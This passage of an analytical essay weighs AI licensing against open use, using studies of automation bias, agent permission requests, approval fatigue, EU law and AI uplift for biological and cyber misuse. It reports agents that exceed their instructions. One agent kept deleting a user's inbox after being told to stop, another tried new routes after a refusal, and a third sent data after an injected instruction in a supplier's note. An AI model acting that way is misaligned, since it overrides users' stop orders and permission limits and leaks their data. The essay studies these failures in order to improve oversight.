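A supporter of licensing could reply that these participants had no training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

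Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. Those with faulty advice scored 73.3%, and their first choice was correct in 76.1% of cases.

This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or action when one should have questioned it. The doctors had medical degrees and had recently taken a course that warned them about over-reliance, but faulty advice still misled them. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. Doctors without it might have done worse.

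There is better evidence that knowing the subject helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
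|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. Users would stop trusting a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so the problem may be smaller in practice than in these figures.

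*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging with only 20 trainee doctors, also found that a higher level of training gave strong protection against wrong estimates from an AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

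These studies therefore give some support to licensing, but mainly to licences that take years to earn. A radiologist learns to read mammograms by reading thousands of them. Nobody has shown that a short course for the public, like the proposed AI driver's licence, would have a similar effect. A person using a general chatbot would also need a specialist's depth of knowledge in every subject he asked about.

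### Changing what the user sees

Designers can try to reduce over-reliance without training anyone, for example by explaining the AI's reasoning. But the same review of medical education found that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

A warning about the specific answer worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave faulty advice in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average accuracy rating from three AI models of different families. Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

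The traffic light gives doctors an outside judgment more than it improves their own, just as a defibrillator analyzes the heart's rhythm for the rescuer. The light requires no medical knowledge from the user, so it might help the public too, but this trial tested only doctors. A green light on a wrong answer could do harm, especially if all three models made the same mistake.

### When the owner is the only supervisor

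A patient can think over a chatbot's advice before acting on it, but the user of an agent has to supervise its actions, often while doing something else.

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, sometimes without being asked. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them on December 2, 2026, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

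The companies run automatic safeguards, but the owner is normally the only person who knows what the agent was supposed to do. A business can require a second employee to approve a large payment, but few households have anyone to do that.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current designs overburden users, who must pursue their own goal while judging each step's accuracy, safety, appropriateness and possible consequences. Expertise alone does not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting but did not set a permission limit. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

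Yan studied how people without a software background supervise an agent. The 113 participants oversaw the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. For others, an AI reviewer decided. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

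Setting rules protected people least, even though it let them think calmly once instead of answering 18 questions. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the people who judged each action, and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer.

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 245 unrequested actions this group faced, 148 (about 60%) went ahead under the rules, and participants had personally approved 133 of those. The 20.1-point gap between the groups implies that people who judged every action still let through roughly 40%.

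Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, because people can welcome an action they didn't ask for. The money and the messages were also imaginary. But the results do not suggest that consumers will reliably stop an agent that exceeds its instructions.

### Better permission requests

A permission request often leaves out what the user needs to know. Suppose someone tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but a hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report". The agent then asks permission to send "report" to the auditor. The request looks fine to the user because the recipient is correct and the file name doesn't reveal that the file contains the full invoices.

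*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four kinds of request. Each of the 80 volunteers, divided into four groups, judged six harmless requests and six that violated the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
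| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The most elaborate version showed the user's instruction word for word and, just above the buttons, the combined effect of the agent's steps. In the invoice case, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from the raw invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. The volunteer still had to notice that this broke the instruction.

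Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the plainest version of the request and the best one. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information well may have reduced them further, but the study is small and its results are also consistent with no effect from arrangement. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest versions.

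Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. With a real agent, nearly all requests are harmless. The best version also took twice as long to read as the plainest, and few people would tolerate that a hundred times a day.

### How often people say yes

The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Its users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

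Most of these requests are for routine commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested how people respond when a command is not routine. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

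Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline reflects approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse over time.

Anthropic's figures also show that the human testers would have added little to the automatic check. The check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

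Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because fewer interruptions make its product more pleasant to use. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. In the earlier tests, the automatic check let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, usually because it wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic said then that the check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. Still, people with more at stake could do several times better than 13.6% and miss most of the dangerous commands.

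In late October, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams. Many of those users are not programmers, so the company has in effect decided that routine user approval is the weaker safeguard.

People who find approval requests tiresome often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the request was hard to understand. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

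Users also cannot always be sure that refusing a request will work. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

Attackers can also exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to deliberately wear users down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. An untrained user who tries to be careful could still fall for these tactics.

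Companies could offer users better choices than repeated permission requests or none. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to repeated approval was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

### What experienced users do differently

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the Anthropic study, reports that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

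One interpretation is that experienced users have learned to supervise better, watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every step. The Decoder, however, describes the rise in interruptions as small. The figures do not show whether the interruptions prevented any harm, or whether people interrupted because they had changed their minds. People who persist with a tool for hundreds of sessions may also have been better at using it from the start.

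Consumers may not be able to catch and correct an agent's mistakes as well as programmers can. A programmer can see that an agent is editing the wrong file and can usually restore the old version. Someone whose agent is negotiating with an insurance company may notice nothing wrong until the policy has lapsed.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but it places the duties on organisations. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

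A separate duty on AI literacy also applies to systems that are not high-risk. Since February 2025, companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally have had to take measures to ensure their staff know enough to handle the systems. The act does not require an exam or certificate.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU amended the act in 2026 to delay them. The Commission had also proposed replacing the companies' literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy.

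None of these duties applies to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A recruiter who uses AI to sort applications will need training, but she needs none to let an agent manage her own savings. Reed and colleagues note that professionals who review an AI's recommendations may come to approve them without checking. They say the professionals' organisation has to counter this through training and procedures, but private users have no organisation to do this for them.

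These duties would be hard to extend to private users, and the experiments give little reason to think a short course would be worth the effort. The supplier's duty is more promising, because a company can build a stop button or a clearer permission request for everyone. But a general personal agent may not count as high-risk, and then the company would not have to meet the act's standard for human oversight.

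### An experiment that would settle the matter

No study described here both compares trained with untrained users on the same task and varies the design. All the doctors in both trials with faulty advice had taken the AI course, as had the 60 doctors in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Hossain and colleagues varied the design but not the training.

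A better experiment would randomly assign members of the public to four groups. Half the participants would take a course of about 20 hours on supervising an agent. Within each half, some would see ordinary permission requests, and the others would see requests that stated the consequences. Everyone would then use an agent for several weeks to pay bills, answer email and book travel. They would each get a budget and could keep whatever was left, so mistakes would cost them money.

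Dangerous requests would have to be rare, perhaps one in a hundred. Researchers could swap them in as Anthropic did, without letting the agent carry them out. If each group had 1,000 participants and each participant answered 200 requests, two of them dangerous, each group would make 2,000 decisions about dangerous requests, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points. The researchers would also count the legitimate requests that people refused, and repeat the test six months later to see whether the effect of the training had faded.

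The case for licensing would be much stronger if trained users caught many more dangerous requests than untrained users, however the requests were presented. If untrained users with the better requests did as well as trained ones, designers could provide most of the protection by improving the requests. Open use would be easier to support if untrained users already caught nearly all dangerous requests in their ordinary form, but the results from Anthropic's testers make that unlikely.

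A fifth group should have only an automatic check. If human approval adds as little to that check as it did in Anthropic's study, companies should stop counting approval as a safeguard. It might then be better to ask for the user's judgment at the start of a task. Claude Code's users approve nearly every individual action, but they reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work.

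## How much harm can people without skills now do with AI?

Someone who intends harm will approve a dangerous action deliberately, so a better permission request won't stop him. Lack of skill often stops such people, though. Many who would like to steal from a bank's customers don't know how to break into its computers.

If lack of skill still stops most people who want to cause harm, open use does little damage, because the law has to deal only with the few who succeed. If AI now supplies the skill, somebody has to screen the users, as licensing does, or their requests, as an AI company's filters do. The choice between open use and screening therefore depends partly on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other available resources, such as a search engine.

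### A model of expected harm

A simple formula gives the harm to expect from one kind of misuse in a year:

expected harm = people who intend it × share who try × chance of success × damage per success

Skill mainly affects the chance of success. It also affects the share of people who try, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work.

The table applies the formula to two kinds of misuse among 1.2 billion users, roughly the number OpenAI reports. All the other figures are invented.

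| | Small fraud | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| People who intend it | 1,200,000 (one user in 1,000) | 120 (one user in 10 million) |
| Share who try in a year | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 0.01% |
| Successes per year | 6,000 | 0.0012 |
| Damage per success | $1,000 | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm per year | $6 million | $1.2 billion |
| Extra harm if the chance of success rises by 0.1 percentage points | $120,000 | $12 billion |

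The fraudsters succeed 6,000 times a year and the attackers about once in 830 years, yet the attackers account for 200 times as much expected harm. If AI added a tenth of a percentage point to each person's chance of success, there would be 120 more frauds a year, which the police might not notice. Each attacker's chance would rise from 0.01% to 0.11%, and an attack would succeed about once every 76 years. No experiment with a few hundred volunteers could detect a rise that small.

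The result of this formula has to be weighed against the cost of a restriction. Otherwise, someone could justify any restriction by putting in a large enough figure for the damage. The cost is also multiplied across more than a billion users. A rule that wasted $10 of each user's time per year would cost $12 billion, as much as the extra harm from the attackers. A rule that affected only a few kinds of biology question would cost far less.

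### How many people would try

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

This is hard to confirm from past attacks. They may have been rare because many people wanted to attack but couldn't, or because hardly anyone wanted to, and AI could add far more attacks in the first case. Suppose one attack has succeeded every ten years. That rate could come from a thousand people trying each year with a 0.01% chance each, or from one person trying each year with a 10% chance. If AI then adds one percentage point to everyone's chance, the thousand people would succeed about ten times a year, and the one person about once every nine years.

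There is a little more evidence about computer crime. In February 2026 a leak exposed the email and payment details of more than 19,000 users of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, according to the South Korean security company AhnLab. Some of those users may have been researchers or merely curious, and some subscribers may never have attacked anyone. Still, 19,000 is a lot of users for one criminal product when so many ordinary chatbots are free.

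### Projects with many steps

A complicated project can fail at any step, so the chance of finishing it is the product of the chances of succeeding at each step. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, assumes that powerful actors are few and weak ones numerous. In the model, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

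Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing each step of an attack, an expert has a 90% chance, and there are 100 novices for every expert. If the attack takes ten steps, about one novice in 1,000 finishes, compared with about one expert in three, so a successful attacker is three or four times as likely to be an expert as a novice. If it takes three steps, one novice in eight finishes, and successful novices outnumber successful experts by about 17 to one.

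An AI system that only gives advice may improve a novice's chance of completing each step. An agent that carries out some of the steps leaves the novice fewer to complete, which could matter more. How many steps an agent can take over depends on whether the work is done on a computer or at a laboratory bench.

### Biology on a computer

Early studies found that AI gave people little extra help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat. An exercise by the research organisation RAND likewise found no significant difference in how workable people's attack plans were with or without AI.

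Models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use that knowledge. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three.

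But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did. The study was also small, with ten people without a science background doing the written tasks and 47 people with technical training doing the programming ones. Some participants had experience testing AI models, which most would-be offenders lack.

The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, as they had with the British adults who asked chatbots about symptoms, so people still weren't getting the full benefit of the models' abilities. Safeguards didn't hold them back much, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses.

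### Biology at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of the time and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the models ran without their usual filters.

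Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

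Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone work may teach laboratory technique better than text does. The models also gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, which novices were poorly placed to notice. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped.

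An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone, but it was too small to produce a significant result.

### What the null result can show

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025. Its designers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Biologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 27% and 12%. The trial found no difference close to either of these, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk as a result.

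The trial is weak evidence against a moderate effect. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these numbers would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Doubling the chance of success doubles the expected harm, so the trial does not rule out an effect that would matter a great deal.

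The laboratory work was easier in some ways than an attacker's would be, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and let participants practise the steps separately instead of joining them into one project. It was harder in that participants could not study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, both of which a determined attacker could do.

The result is least informative about current models. METR counted four new leading models released during the trial, and companies have released many more since it ended in August 2025. AI agents can now carry out long digital tasks that the trial's participants had to manage themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have outperformed the typical expert on some DNA-design and laboratory-automation tasks. If robots take over more bench work, a lack of manual skill will stop fewer people from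 causing harm.

Even if AI made novices much better at laboratory work, the risk of an attack would not rise by as much. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with human-caused outbreaks being twice as likely. The smaller increase seems reasonable, since laboratory work is only part of what an attacker has to get right.

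### Experts with bad intentions

Some critics think the focus on novices is a mistake. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI's boost to experts' abilities matters more and will come first. In Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, warn that attention to lone individuals leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

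Anthropic's tests give this criticism some support. In 2026 the company reported a test in which biologists with doctorates planned how someone might cause a biological catastrophe. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. Even the best plans were not fully workable. An expert who needs help with one or two remaining steps may gain more from AI than a beginner who needs help with all of them.

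This matters for licensing because a hostile expert may well have an institution to vouch for him. Novices matter more when anyone can use the system, because there are so many of them.

### What the companies have concluded

AI companies have acted before getting proof of harm. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm but had chosen to be cautious.

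Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

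These judgments are consistent with the laboratory trial. A company that waits for a significant result in novices could release several more powerful models before it gets one. METR therefore recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

### The attacks on South Korean finance

Computer crime requires no laboratory work, and an AI agent can do much of the work itself. In early October 2026, South Korean banks began reporting thefts of customer data. By October 14, regulators had counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, Park (2026) reported in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The data included names, contact details and national identity numbers, but regulators had found no sign that account or card numbers had leaked. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers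 were affected, while KB Kookmin and Hana reported 119 and 89, according to Lee (2026) in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*.

The security company CrowdStrike traced servers behind the campaign and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which The Korea Times summarises in *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that applies AI to security testing. He mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and to a lesser extent two other companies' models, which he ran through Anthropic's Claude Code. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that he speaks Chinese and wanted money. Nobody has confirmed his identity, and regulators were still investigating whether one group carried out all the attacks.

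When asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team, answered "All of it" (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, also concluded that people could now use AI to hack "with ease even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

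"Unskilled" may slightly understate the attacker's abilities. He asked an AI system to write him a résumé as a security researcher with a degree from a technical university. The résumé could be false, but he knew enough to run servers and combine several AI products. The case also doesn't show how well he would have done without AI. People with modest skills were using ready-made attack programs decades before chatbots existed, so he might have managed part of the attack without it.

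Poor security at the banks also contributed. Meyers told Moon that it had allowed the attack to succeed, and that the attacker got in through supporting systems rather than the core banking ones. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection against such attacks, but regulators did find deficiencies, such as missing security updates, at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy of protecting the targets would have helped.

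The developer of ARTEX stopped releasing public versions after the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). People who already had a copy could keep it.

### New ability or greater speed

AI can give people abilities they lacked or help them work faster with skills they already have. Both can increase harm. A skilled hacker who uses AI to attack a hundred companies in the time he once needed for ten may do ten times the damage. Reports of AI-assisted crime often mix the two, but only cases where AI gave someone a new ability show that lack of skill no longer prevents harm.

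In many of the best-known cases, AI mostly helped attackers work faster. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code in a large campaign of attacks. The Asia Business Daily's *Hacking Attacks Automated by AI Advancements* says AI can now do more than 90% of such work without human involvement. The attackers in that campaign were already skilled, and the part they did themselves may have been the hardest. OpenAI's *Korean-language malware support* (2025) describes banned accounts whose activity overlapped with known attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions, which suggests that their users were experienced too.

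CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks using AI in its 2026 threat report than a year earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cyberattacks Using AI Up 89%*. Some of that rise must come from existing criminals adopting AI, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the attackers were new.

In other cases, it is harder to tell whether AI saved an expert time or let a less skilled attacker do something he otherwise couldn't. In May 2026 Google reported a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw, the first such attack it believed someone had developed with AI, according to The Financial News' *North Korean hacking groups are also arming themselves with AI* (2026). Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker whose AI agent chose targets and started attacks without human intervention.

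Anthropic's August 2025 report on misuse gives clearer examples of AI letting people do things they couldn't do before. One person sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a copy, and seemed unable to build its main components without Claude. The report also describes North Korean workers who got and kept programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities, although they apparently could not write basic code or professional English without AI. Together with the South Korean attacks, these cases cast serious doubt on the idea that lack of skill still stops most computer crime, but they don't show how often AI enables crimes that people couldn't otherwise commit.

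### The cases that nobody reports

Case reports cover only the offenders someone noticed. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) recounts that the South Korean attacker had left his own folders open on the internet, including his conversations with AI systems. A more careful person might have left investigators very little evidence. Reported cases may therefore overstate the share of AI-assisted offenders who are beginners and understate the total number of such offenders.

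The count also depends on how hard people look. The number of affected South Korean firms rose from seven to 16 as companies checked their systems. Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to count.

The public also rarely hears about failures. If 10,000 beginners tried to break into a company with AI's help and ten succeeded, the public would hear about some of the ten. We couldn't distinguish this from 20 people trying and ten succeeding by counting successes alone, although each person who tried would be much more dangerous in the second case. Case reports also don't show how many of the ten would have succeeded without AI.

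### Measurements that would settle the question

For biology, researchers should repeat the laboratory trial with current models and many more people. If about 6.6% of the control group again finish, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and METR recommends running such trials about twice a year.

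A new trial should include people with some biological training as well as novices. It should also test the models with and without their filters, because the 2025 trial could not show how much protection filters provide. If novices using unfiltered models do no better than the control group, there is less reason to restrict their questions. If they do much better, but only when the filters are off, the filters are worth a good deal of inconvenience.

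Researchers could run a similar experiment on computer crime without harming anyone by using isolated practice networks. They would recruit people with no technical training, computer science students and professional testers, and randomly give each person either an AI agent or only the attack tools that existed before AI. Some networks would have every security update, and others would have the gaps that South Korean regulators found. The researchers would record what share of people got in and how long they took. If beginners with AI succeeded only against neglected networks, spending money on repairs would probably do more good than checking users.

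It is harder to measure how many people try to use AI to cause harm. An independent auditor could read a random sample of conversations from each large AI company, with names removed, and estimate how many users seek serious help with a crime and how many get it. If the sample included conversations that no filter had flagged, it would also show what the filters miss.

Police could also record, in every solved case of computer crime, whether the offender had technical training or similar earlier offences. Careless offenders would still be over-represented, but the trend could be informative if that bias stayed about the same from year to year. A growing share of offenders without any technical background would suggest that AI is giving people new abilities. More crimes by the same experienced offenders would suggest that AI mainly helps them work faster.
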